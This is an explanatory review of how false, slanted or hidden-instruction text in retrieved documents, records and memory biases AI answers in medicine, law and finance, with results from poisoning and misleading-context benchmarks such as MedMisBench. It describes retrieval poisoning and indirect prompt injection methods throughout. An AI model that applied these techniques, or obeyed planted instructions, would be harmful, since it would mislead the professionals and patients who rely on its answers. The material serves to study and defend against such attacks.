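# Context Contamination in Legal, Medical and Financial AI: How Tainted Inputs Bias Answers, Why Users Miss It, and What Provenance Checks Can Do

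## What context contamination is and how it reaches an AI system

Context contamination occurs when a language model works from text containing false, slanted or instruction-bearing material that shifts its answer. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, draws partly on what it learned in training and partly on its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer. The context includes the user's question, standing instructions from the company that runs the product, passages from a document search, uploaded files and notes saved from earlier sessions. Someone may have planted the bad material deliberately, or it may have got in by accident. Either way, the model itself stays the same, and the person reading the answer usually sees nothing unusual.

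Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai created a simple case of context contamination. They took real hospital discharge summaries and added a single fabricated recommendation to each. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". According to Mount Sinai's February 2026 press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several of the nine models tested accepted this as ordinary guidance and did not flag it as unsafe. If a ward had asked one of those models to summarise the note, the summary could have included the milk advice alongside sound recommendations.

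Medicine, law and finance are exposed to context contamination for similar reasons. Decisions in these fields depend on particular documents, such as a patient's chart, a contract or an annual report, and a model cannot make up for a document it does not have. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a benchmark built on companies' annual reports, models consistently failed when the search step did not deliver the right passage. Errors also have serious consequences, and a professional signs off on the result. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that listen to a consultation and draft a note, which the clinician edits and signs. It warns that these drafts can contain unsupported details or get the order of events wrong, and that clinicians may review them too quickly.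 Lawyers who sign filings and analysts who put their names to recommendations are in a similar position.

### From document to answer

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and puts the passages it finds into the context before the model answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: sources, indexing, retrieval, context assembly, answer generation, and response delivery. Tainted material can enter at several of these stages.

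A law firm's assistant might draw on a shared drive, the firm's own precedents and documents that the opposing side handed over in litigation. A bank's assistant might also use news feeds and company filings. Many of the people who write this material work outside the organisation that relies on it, and some have a stake in the answer. For clinical systems, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) names three routes: documents from retrieval, notes in the electronic health record, and the patient's own account of their history.

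Indexing software then cuts each document into chunks. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks shared 64 or 100 tokens so that a point falling on a boundary would still appear whole in one of them. With this overlap, one false sentence can appear in two chunks, which gives a search two chances to find it.

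The index holds its sources as they were when they were downloaded. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* describes a clinical prototype whose developers downloaded 9,559 files from the medical reference StatPearls on 2 March 2025. They removed licences, credits and reference lists, indexed the remaining text, and kept a link from each file to its original web address. If StatPearls later revises an article, the prototype keeps answering from the March text until somebody updates the index.

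When a question arrives, the system ranks the chunks by how closely they resemble it. Older methods count shared words, while newer ones convert the question and every chunk into long lists of numbers and look for chunks whose numbers are close to the question's. Neither checks whether a passage is true. The system then keeps only the top few chunks, two to five in the experiments by Pereira and colleagues. A tainted passage that ranks too low to be kept cannot affect the answer, and one near the bottom of those kept often has little effect.

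The settings of this search matter a good deal. Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations with planted passages, which are placed where a model will read them in order to change its answers. Keeping five results instead of the baseline two raised the chance that a planted passage was among them by about nine percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the document collection pushed planted passages down the ranking by about 1.7 places, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared when both copies held planted text. These are average effects from a regression, based on one way of writing the passages and only 100 pairs of general-knowledge questions, so the exact figures will not carry over to a hospital or a bank. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, which covers 225 combinations of document collection,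 search method, question and target information, shows that medical search is open to the same problem.

Software then assembles the context. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates this with a financial assistant. The context begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that tell the assistant to be helpful and concise. The user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and the system adds two documents from its store. The user's next question is about "their" operating cash flow, which makes sense only because the earlier exchange is still in the context. An error in an early answer can therefore cause an error in a later one.

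The system prompt and saved memory are especially hard for users to inspect. Users normally can't see the system prompt, so if a vendor wrote into it a preference for a bank's own funds, customers would see only the recommendations. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, an industry group that publishes guidance on software security, warns that tainted text saved to an assistant's memory can keep shaping its behaviour in later sessions.

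Finally the model writes an answer and the user reads it, perhaps with a list of citations underneath. Those citations can make an answer look evidence-based even when the sources are poor, an effect that Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026) call "apparent transparency" in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*. As Xu and colleagues point out, an attacker can taint the answer without changing the model or the user's question. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 concern tampering with the documents before any search takes place. That count reflects what researchers have studied and doesn't measure how often each kind of tampering happens in practice.

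### False content, slant and hidden instructions

False content is the easiest form to recognise once someone points it out. The cold milk is one example. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 10,932 medical questions with accompanying misleading statements, illustrates another, in which a made-up threshold, worded as though it came from an authority, moves a model from the correct management of a melanoma to a wrong option. False content need not include any supporting detail. Linzmayer and Elhadad compare fabricated clinical evidence with a bare assertion that a certain answer is correct, and count both as misleading context.

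The melanoma statement relies on claimed provenance, which is an unsupported claim in a passage about its own origin. Anyone can type "according to the guideline". Verified provenance is a record of a text's origin and changes that a reader can check independently of the text, for example through a digital signature. An assistant that receives only the words of a passage cannot check the claim.

Slant is harder to deal with because every sentence in the context may be true. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant retrieves five judgments on a disputed clause, all real and correctly quoted, and all from courts that sided with the client's position. A memo based on those five will describe each case accurately but badly overstate the client's chances of winning. Portincasa and colleagues describe medical answers that are literally accurate yet misleading because they omit contrary evidence or present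 a finding without its original setting. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search system can favour the largest collection and a user's phrasing can bring up passages that agree with it.

A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model and concealed from the human reader. It directs the model to do something, such as favour one party or leave out a warning, whereas false content and slant misdescribe the world. Concealment is possible because software extracting a page's text may pick up characters that a person looking at the page does not see. Security writers call the technique indirect prompt injection. NIST defines it by the attacker's ability to modify outside material that the model will read. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the assistant is the one trying to override its instructions. In a law firm, for example, an honest associate might give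 the assistant documents from the other side that contain a hidden instruction.

### Planted and accidental contamination

Hidden instructions are nearly always deliberate, but false or slanted material often is not. A superseded policy left on a shared drive can mislead an assistant as effectively as a forgery. For this reason, *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review, calls for testing guideline assistants' version control, and their performance after each guideline update, before clinicians rely on them. The problem develops more slowly in medical records. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe a diagnostic error that staff copy from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history.

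AI tools now write some clinical notes, which is another way for errors to get in. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this risk on 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records that predates AI note-writing. One model rewrote a passage in a patient's notes in two versions, the second of which added a possible diagnosis that the record did not contain, hedged as a doctor would hedge it. Another model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from each version. The edit caused the added diagnosis to appear in the summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis was one that commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. With five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2% across the two kinds of diagnosis.

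The summaries nearly always presented the added diagnosis as a possibility and rarely as fact. The usual quality scores for summaries did not reflect the error. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is tiny and the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the experiment shows that a false diagnosis can reach a summary this way but gives little indication of how often that happens in a working hospital.

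### Training-data poisoning and hallucination

Training-data poisoning, a better-known problem, produces similar symptoms. In this attack, someone tampers with the data developers use to build a model. NIST gives the example of a dataset published as a list of web addresses. An attacker buys some of the domains after publication and replaces the pages, so developers who download the dataset train on the replacements. The damage is then part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used and remains after the bad page is removed. Contaminated context affects one answer at a time. Removing the passage and asking again corrects the answer, unless the system has saved the material to memory or somebody has copied the bad answer into the record.

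Hallucination is fluent text that no fact or source supports. A model that lacks the relevant facts may produce a plausible guideline recommendation that no guideline contains. Supplying documents greatly reduces this problem. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* tested models on clinical questions drawn from a German guideline on jaw and facial surgery, with and without passages from the guideline. With the passages, the rate of invented content fell from 42% to 4%, as scored by an automated judge.

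That remedy also lets contamination in. The more faithfully a model follows its documents, the less it invents and the more it depends on the documents being right. A check that compares the answer with its source will catch an invented recommendation but miss the cold milk, because the milk really is in the note. *The First Contamination*, a commentary on legal AI, argues that lawyers tend to blame hallucination for a confident wrong answer when the trouble often began earlier, in the user's framing of the question or in old decisions about how to name and organise the files. The commentary has no data on how often this happens, but the distinction matters to anyone tracing an error.

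### How researchers measure the effect

The basic tool is the paired run, which means asking the same question twice, once with a given piece of context and once without it. In an invented example, a hospital tests its assistant on 100 multiple-choice questions, and the assistant gets 80 right on the clean run. The hospital then repeats each question with a false passage that favours one wrong option.

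| Answer with the false passage | Right on the clean run (80) | Wrong on the clean run (20) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| The wrong option the passage favours | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Some other wrong option | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the tainted material is added. It covers only the 80 questions in the first column of figures, because the answers to the other 20 were already wrong. Of the 80, 28 became wrong, a rate of 35%. Zhou and colleagues use this definition and add a targeted version that counts only switches to the option the passage favours. Here that is 20 of 80, or 25%. The other eight answers became wrong without switching to that option. Accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 80% to 56%. This drop is 24 points, although 28 correct answers were lost, because four answers that were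 wrong without the tainted material became correct with it.

Uptake is how often the model gives the answer that the tainted material favours, here 31 times in 100. Because the model would have given some of those answers anyway, Linzmayer and Elhadad subtract the clean rate, which is how often it gives the same answer without the tainted passage. If the clean rate were 5 in 100, the passage would account for 26 percentage points.

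Pereira and colleagues count differently. They sort answers into three outcomes (the model declines to answer, answers correctly, or gives a manipulated answer) and report the rate of manipulated answers as attack success. By this measure, the attack success rate in the table would be about 31% of all 100 questions. A model that often declines would look safe, though it might be of little use in a hospital. Random variation also makes comparison harder, since a model can answer the same question differently on two identical runs. When Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries to patient records, the harm to later summaries was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs, and they could detect it only by averaging over many admissions.

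The remaining measure is disclosure, which is whether the model's reasoning trace or visible answer mentions the material that influenced the decision. The trace is intermediate text that many current models write before the answer, and many providers withhold it in full. Linzmayer and Elhadad score the trace and the answer separately because a clinician typically has only the answer. They call a text silent if it never mentions the planted statement. A model that gives a silent answer may have ignored the statement or followed it without comment, so the clean run is also needed to tell which happened.

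## Why one passage can change an answer

A paired run can show that a passage changed an answer, but not why. Part of the reason is that an AI assistant joins the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes them all in the same way. Ordinary software, by contrast, keeps instructions apart from data. Developers often label where a document starts and ends, but the labels are only more text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful practice that does not create a hard security boundary. A sentence in a contract can therefore affect the model much as a user's request would.

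*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot block every hidden instruction if it puts text from different origins into one shared internal representation. Such a model cannot reliably recover where each piece of text came from, and untrusted text feeds into the calculations that determine what the model does next. An attacker can also word the same instruction in endless ways, and training can cover only some of them. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, an old software flaw that lets data overwrite the memory controlling a program. Programmers contained it only after decades of layered defences and a move to safer programming languages. The proof rules out perfect prevention, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed, and a model could still resist nearly all of them.

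Separating different kinds of text may help. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), small models trained to take in each kind as a separate stream resisted prompt injection better than versions trained on a single stream, although the training included no examples of attacks. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still do harm even when a system follows no outside instructions. For example, a perfect barrier between instructions and data would still have let the cold milk advice through as ordinary data.

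### How search concentrates planted text

Search can turn a tiny share of a document collection into most of what the model reads. Suppose a hospital's collection holds 1,000,000 passages, and someone has planted 5 of them, all about one drug interaction. Those 5 make up 0.0005% of the collection. When a nurse asks about the interaction, the system retrieves the five passages that most resemble the question. If three of those are planted, they make up 60% of the retrieved passages.

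A large collection gives little protection, because nearly all of it is irrelevant to the question. Planted passages compete only with genuine passages on the same subject, which may be few. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested a defence with five planted texts per question and found that most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts. If five planted and five clean passages were equally likely to rank well, planted text would take an average of 2.5 of the top five places.

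Planted passages sometimes fail. The test with five planted texts follows *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which gives two reasons for its own failures. Sometimes clean passages stayed in the results, and sometimes the planted passage, which a language model had written, happened to include the correct answer. Planted text also reached people it was not aimed at, as when a passage written for one question about Star Wars came up for a different one.

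The search method also affects how often planted passages are retrieved. In experiments by Pereira and colleagues, searches that counted shared words retrieved them most often. Following links between related documents instead lowered the chance of retrieving one by about 17 percentage points, and comparing texts as lists of numbers lowered it by about 4. These reductions depended heavily on the set of questions, so a bank could not assume the same benefit on its own files. Chunk length and overlap made no consistent difference.

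The model that wrote the answer had an even larger effect. The rate of manipulated answers was about 17 points higher with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b than with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Llama also declined to answer more often, by about 8 points, so some of its apparent resistance came from giving no answer.

### Weighing a passage as evidence

The effect of a tainted passage depends on how strongly the model already favours the right answer and how much weight it gives the passage. Suppose that, without documents, a model puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the right answer, or an 80% chance. It then reads a passage supporting the wrong answer and treats that text as ten times likelier to appear if the wrong answer is true than if the right one is. The odds become 4 to 10, and the chance of the right answer falls to 4 in 14, or about 29%.

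Two more copies of that passage should change nothing, since they contain no new information. A model that counts them as independent confirmations will multiply the odds against the right answer by ten for each copy. The odds of the right answer are then 4 to 1,000, a chance of about 0.4%. Three independent passages would justify that drop. The ten-to-one weight is also generous for a passage of unknown origin, and knowing who wrote it would change the figure.

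Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how much weight current models give to reports that depend on one another. Their prompts described two sources, each issuing three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each prompt stated that a report was right 65% of the time and how far reports from the same source depended on one another, so the researchers could calculate the correct weight exactly. Three pure copies should count as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 2.9, which multiplies the odds by roughly 6 instead of 1.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct weight when the reports overlapped only partly.

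Telling the models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and threw away good evidence. The experiment also told the models which reports shared a source, information that usually doesn't come with retrieved passages in practice.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of wire services, shared ownership and syndication. It then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets.

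| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The figures are the share of false claims that each model accepted as true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1%. Llama 3.2 appeared to respond to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. More copies did not always raise its acceptance rate, which fell back to 44% with ten. All four models are well behind the current best, and the Opus and Sol results suggest that stronger models can count copies properly when told how the reports are related. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a separate weakness, since one unverified report was nearly always enough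 for it to accept a claim.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When documents conflicted, the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating information from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

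### How much weight the model's own answer keeps

The odds example assumes that a model gives full weight to what it favoured before it read the passage. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption in more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models. They first measured how probable each answer was without outside evidence, and then showed the model a proposed answer. Their account comes down to a short formula:

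final odds = (original odds)ʷ × strength of the new evidence

Here w is the weight on the model's original view. For a perfectly rational reader, w is 1. In nine models working on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. With those weights, the single ten-to-one passage in the earlier example would leave the right answer with a 12% to 20% chance instead of 29%.

In practice the new evidence was often far stronger than ten to one. In the arithmetic tests it favored the proposed answer by a factor of at least a thousand. Some of that is reasonable, because a calculator is unlikely to land on one particular wrong number by chance. But all nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came as the output of a tool than when a user stated it, and more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is". The models therefore gave extra trust to an answer based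 on its claimed source.

Models were most easily misled by errors they already tended to make. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and other comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. A planted passage that repeats a common misconception may therefore do more harm than one that makes an unusual claim.

Models may use an answer they can recognize as wrong, so improving their ability to check answers may not solve the problem. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge proposed solutions to logic puzzles, then showed them the same solutions while they were solving the puzzles. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected. These puzzles have short answers, and the rates may be different for a long memo or a clinical summary.

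### The comparison with animal learning

Another account borrows from psychology. The Rescorla–Wagner model, which dates from the 1970s, describes how an animal learns to associate a signal, such as a bell, with an outcome, such as food. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, applied it to contexts that mix good and bad material. The change in association after one more exposure to signal i is

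ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − Vᵢ − γ Σ Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association with signal i, and ΔVᵢ is how much it changes. αᵢ is how noticeable the signal is (for example, how loud the bell is), and β is how fast the animal learns. λ is the maximum total association the signals can reach together. Σ Vⱼ is the total strength of the other signals' associations, and γ, which is 1 by default, sets how much that total counts against signal i. The bracket is the room left for learning, so a signal with a weak association gains more from one exposure than a signal with a strong one.

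For language models, Wang and colleagues interpret Vᵢ as the probability that the answer draws on one type of context, such as accurate text or fake news. These probabilities add up to about 1, and λ is 1, so each extra piece of a given type increases that type's influence in proportion to 1 − Vᵢ. If fake news has 10% of the influence and accurate text has 90%, one more piece of fake news has nine times the effect of one more accurate piece, assuming the two are equally noticeable.

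Putting those assumptions into the formula gives αᵢβ(1 − γ)(1 − Vᵢ), but the paper mistakenly divides by 1 − γ instead of multiplying. At the default γ = 1, the correct version predicts no change. In practice, the researchers avoid this problem by estimating the constants from each model's observed behaviour. The predicted curves can still match the data, but the match is less impressive than if the theory had fixed the constants in advance.

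The experiments are more useful than the formula. The team built a test set of 7,607 questions with relevant material and four kinds of bad material: fake news, hate speech, private information and false facts. Each model received 20 segments of text, and the share of bad segments rose from 0% to 95%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored the answers out of 100 for agreement with a reference answer and for leaving out the bad material.

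| Model | No bad segments | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2 after retraining | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

The first bad segment lowered Qwen2's score by 12 points, nearly as much as the next 18 combined. Llama 3.2 lost 7 points to the first and hardly any after that. Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's quality dropped 23% when they added one piece of fake news to twenty accurate pieces. Half the score depends on keeping bad material out of the answer, and a single bad segment is enough to prevent that, so the scoring may explain some of the steep early drop.

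The pattern was less clear in a programming test where some of the code given to the model contained bugs. The paper describes a sharp early fall that levels off, but GPT-3.5's results only partly fit that description. Its score fell from 100 to 90 when 5% of the code was faulty, but it lost 35 points between 45% and 95%, more than it had lost up to 45%.

The remedy, RW-Steering, retrains the model to judge each segment before answering, using training examples that contain both the judgement and the answer. Extra examples with only a few bad segments prepare it for cases where it misses some. After retraining, Qwen2 scored between 74 and 78 at every level of contamination, and the best model improved by 39.8% on average. Teaching models to recognise bad material as a separate skill worked less well, because they often recognised it and used it anyway, much as Kawada and Kellis found with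 logic puzzles. Wang and colleagues retrained only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. The method also did better with obvious fake news than with subtle factual errors, which are likely to be the greater worry in a hospital or a law firm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, call the outsized effect of rare or new material "associative amplification" and argue that it can help as well as harm. In one of their studies, examples of non-standard Swahili making up less than 5% of the context improved a model's handling of texts from Kenyan communities. In another, bad documents making up less than 3% of the retrieved material led to toxic answers or leaks of private information.

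This remains an analogy, because an animal's associations change over repeated experiences, while a language model's parameters stay fixed as it answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention, the process by which a model relates each token to the others, shifts weight towards surprising text. However, they did not measure this shift, and they acknowledge that no full computational model exists yet. A curve that falls quickly and then flattens could have many other causes. Kawada and Kellis offer more direct evidence about the mechanism, because they altered the internal workings of models and watched the answers change. In a Llama model and a Qwen model, the proposed answer took effect about 80% of the way through the network. The effect came mainly from the proposed answer becoming more likely, and much less from the correct one becoming less likely.

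### When the model may use only its documents

Many workplace assistants are told to answer only from the documents supplied. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, studied the effect of this instruction in a small system built on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,911 generated answers to factual questions. The system retrieved three passages for each question. Fasolino then swapped a name or number, or inserted a "not", in some of the passages before the model read them, to test what happens if someone tampers with text after the search has finished.

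The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly when it had no documents and could use its own knowledge. It answered 77.6% correctly when it was given clean retrieved passages and told to use only those. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With clean retrieval, it got eight questions wrong that it could answer without documents, and in each case the search had missed the relevant passage. Without documents, the model correctly named the team that the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, but with them it responded that it did not have enough information.

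Among questions that the model answered correctly with clean passages, the attack success rate was 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. When the software tried to alter a passage but found nothing to change, the rate was 0.4%, so random variation explains very little of the effect.

These rates count a refusal as a failure, and many of the failures were refusals. The model repeated the false detail in only 10.8% of all answers with one altered passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. In more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also stated that the information was insufficient, so a refusal did not mean that it had rejected the false detail.

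Fasolino concludes that the model followed the instruction so strictly that it never weighed its own knowledge against the documents. In the odds example, the instruction pushes the weight on the original view towards zero. A single passage favouring the wrong answer ten to one would then leave the right answer with about a 9% chance, however confident the model was beforehand.

The study covers one small model and only 37 different questions, many of them about famous people and places that the model probably met in training. Removing the documents also meant changing the instruction, so the gap between 83.7% and 77.6% can't be attributed to the documents alone. The model's refusal to answer any question when given irrelevant passages is much harder to dismiss.

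### Why deference is hard to train away

Organisations install these systems to get answers that follow their documents. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists the reasons: the model can use internal material missing from its training data, it invents less, and staff can check its answers against the source. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) makes a similar case for insurance, where a company may need to trace each response to particular documents.

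For private facts, such as the notice period in a client's contract or a patient's potassium level this morning, a model often has no sensible alternative to trusting the document it is given. It has nothing to weigh against a false figure, and a model that distrusted the document would be useless for the task.

Kawada and Kellis also found that all nine models tested on arithmetic did better when they always consulted a source that is right 80% of the time, and makes plausible errors otherwise, than when they never consulted it. On problems the models could almost never solve alone, a wrong answer that was close to the truth raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, but on problems they could normally solve, the same kind of wrong answer cut it from 76% to 22%. No fixed rule about how far to trust the source was best for every problem.

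Some research therefore aims to make models more selective. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes a training method, TRACE, that tries to preserve a model's use of correct passages while teaching it to resist misleading ones. The paper tests both abilities, because a model could easily gain one by losing the other.

The hardest cases are passages that contradict what the model learned in training, because such a passage might be false or might be this year's guideline replacing last year's. Metales and colleagues gave models both lies about familiar facts and genuine updates to them. Three identical reports raised phi4's acceptance of the lies from 7% to 24%, and of the updates from 5% to 20%. Training phi4 to resist passages that contradict its knowledge would probably make it reject more updates as well as more lies.

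## Experiments with medical questions

Medical exam questions suit this research because each has an agreed right answer, so researchers can count how many answers become wrong when false text is added. MedMisBench (Zhou et al., June 2026), the test set that supplied the melanoma example, does this on a large scale.

### MedMisBench: one false sentence

Zhou and colleagues began with 25,726 questions from five existing collections, ranging from licensing-exam questions to a Chinese set that follows patients through their care. They dropped questions that depended on an image or lacked a single right answer, and those where a false claim could not plausibly support the wrong options without making one of them correct. For each of the remaining 10,932 questions, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, wrote one sentence in support of every answer option, 48,889 sentences in all.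 The sentence for the right option was true and the rest were false.

The false sentences come in five kinds. Some reverse the direction or order of a medical relationship, and some shift a numerical threshold. Others reinterpret one of the patient's symptoms or characteristics so that it points to the wrong diagnosis, or give great importance to an irrelevant detail. The last kind invents an exception, such as a reason not to give the standard treatment. Each sentence is attributed to the patient, to an authority such as a guideline or hospital protocol, or to no particular source.

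Each model answered every question in three conditions: with no added text, with one false sentence, and with the sentences for all the options together. Zhou and colleagues tested 11 configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings (how much the model works through a problem before answering). All figures are percentages.

| Model, release date and reasoning setting | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, one false sentence | Attack success, one false sentence | Attack success, a sentence for every option |
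|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), high | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1 | 32.6 | 61.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), medium | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026), medium | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), medium | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 18.9 |
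| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B (April 2026) | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 31.7 |
| MedGemma 27B (May 2025) | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (April 2026) | 47.0 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 41.1 |
| Mean | 71.1 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 18.7 |

On average, one false sentence led a model to change about half of its correct answers to wrong ones. Models switched to the option the sentence supported in 45.4% of initially correct answers and to another wrong option in only 6.1%. The weakest models were less predictable. Qwen3.6 lost 65.1% of its correct answers but switched to the supported option in only 44.8%, so part of its attack success rate reflects general instability.

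Accuracy nearly recovered, to 70.5%, when the models saw a sentence for every option, but the added text still turned some correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning lost about 3 points on questions it had first answered correctly. It gained about 7 on questions it had first answered wrongly, since the context now contained a true sentence for the right answer, and its overall score rose from 81.3% to 85.0%. MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine, lost more than half of its correct answers when given a sentence for every option.

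The strong models' recovery fits the odds calculation for weighing evidence. When each option has one sentence supporting it, the sentences roughly cancel out and the answer depends mostly on the model's own knowledge. Real search results seldom include one statement for each possible answer, so a hospital can't count on the same protection from retrieving more text.

### Claimed sources and the highest scorer

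False claims succeeded 69.5% of the time when attributed to a supposed authority, 65.2% when given no source, and 18.5% when attributed to the patient. Invented exceptions (64.1%) and altered thresholds (60.9%) did far more damage than irrelevant details (20.9%).

The average for authority hides a difference between companies. All six configurations of Google models gave way more often to a supposed authority, such as a fake guideline, than to an unsourced statement, by 5 to 14 points. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way more often to the unsourced statement, by 8 or 9 points. The only pattern common to every model was greater resistance to the patient's claims. This may be because exam questions often feature patients who are mistaken about their own illness.

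Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning had the best accuracy without added text, but it lost 65.0% of its correct answers when one false sentence was added. GPT-5.4 scored only two points lower without added text and lost 36.1%. The two models had similar medical knowledge by this measure, so most of the difference must come from how much weight they gave the added claim. Gemini accepted 94.1% of false claims from an authority and 84.6% of unsourced ones, but only 13.9% of those from patients. It tended to treat official-sounding text as fact, a weakness that an ordinary exam doesn't reveal because it contains no false official text.

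More reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the attack success rate by about three points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it by about three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, accuracy on medical questions rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but attack success also rose, from 37.5% to 54.0%. Zhou and colleagues did not establish the cause, but extra reasoning may make a model apply a stated rule more thoroughly without making it question the rule.

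In a small test on the 93 hardest questions, the models kept far more of their correct answers when they could check the claim with web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 22 of its 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite improved less, losing 18 of 23 without search and 11 of 27 with it. A warning that the added text might be false helped Gemini 3.1 Pro less than search did. On a sample of 600 questions, the warning cut the attack success rate in three models by 10 to 14 percentage points, to between 28.5% and 57.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored about four points lower on the original questions when it had the warning.

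### How sound and how harmful the MedMisBench answers were

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries checked a sample of 89 questions. The panel judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added in 84.3% of the questions, and that the added sentence was clearly false in only 73.0%. Some answers counted as failures may therefore have been reasonable, especially when the added sentence described a local protocol, because a doctor who learns that a hospital requires a certain treatment might well follow the requirement.

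The panel also rated what could happen if someone acted on the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to those 89 questions.

| Panel's judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong, relied on the false claim, and could cause serious harm | 34 |
| Wrong, with low or moderate potential harm | 41 |
| Right, and rejected the false claim | 5 |
| Mixed or partial recovery | 9 |

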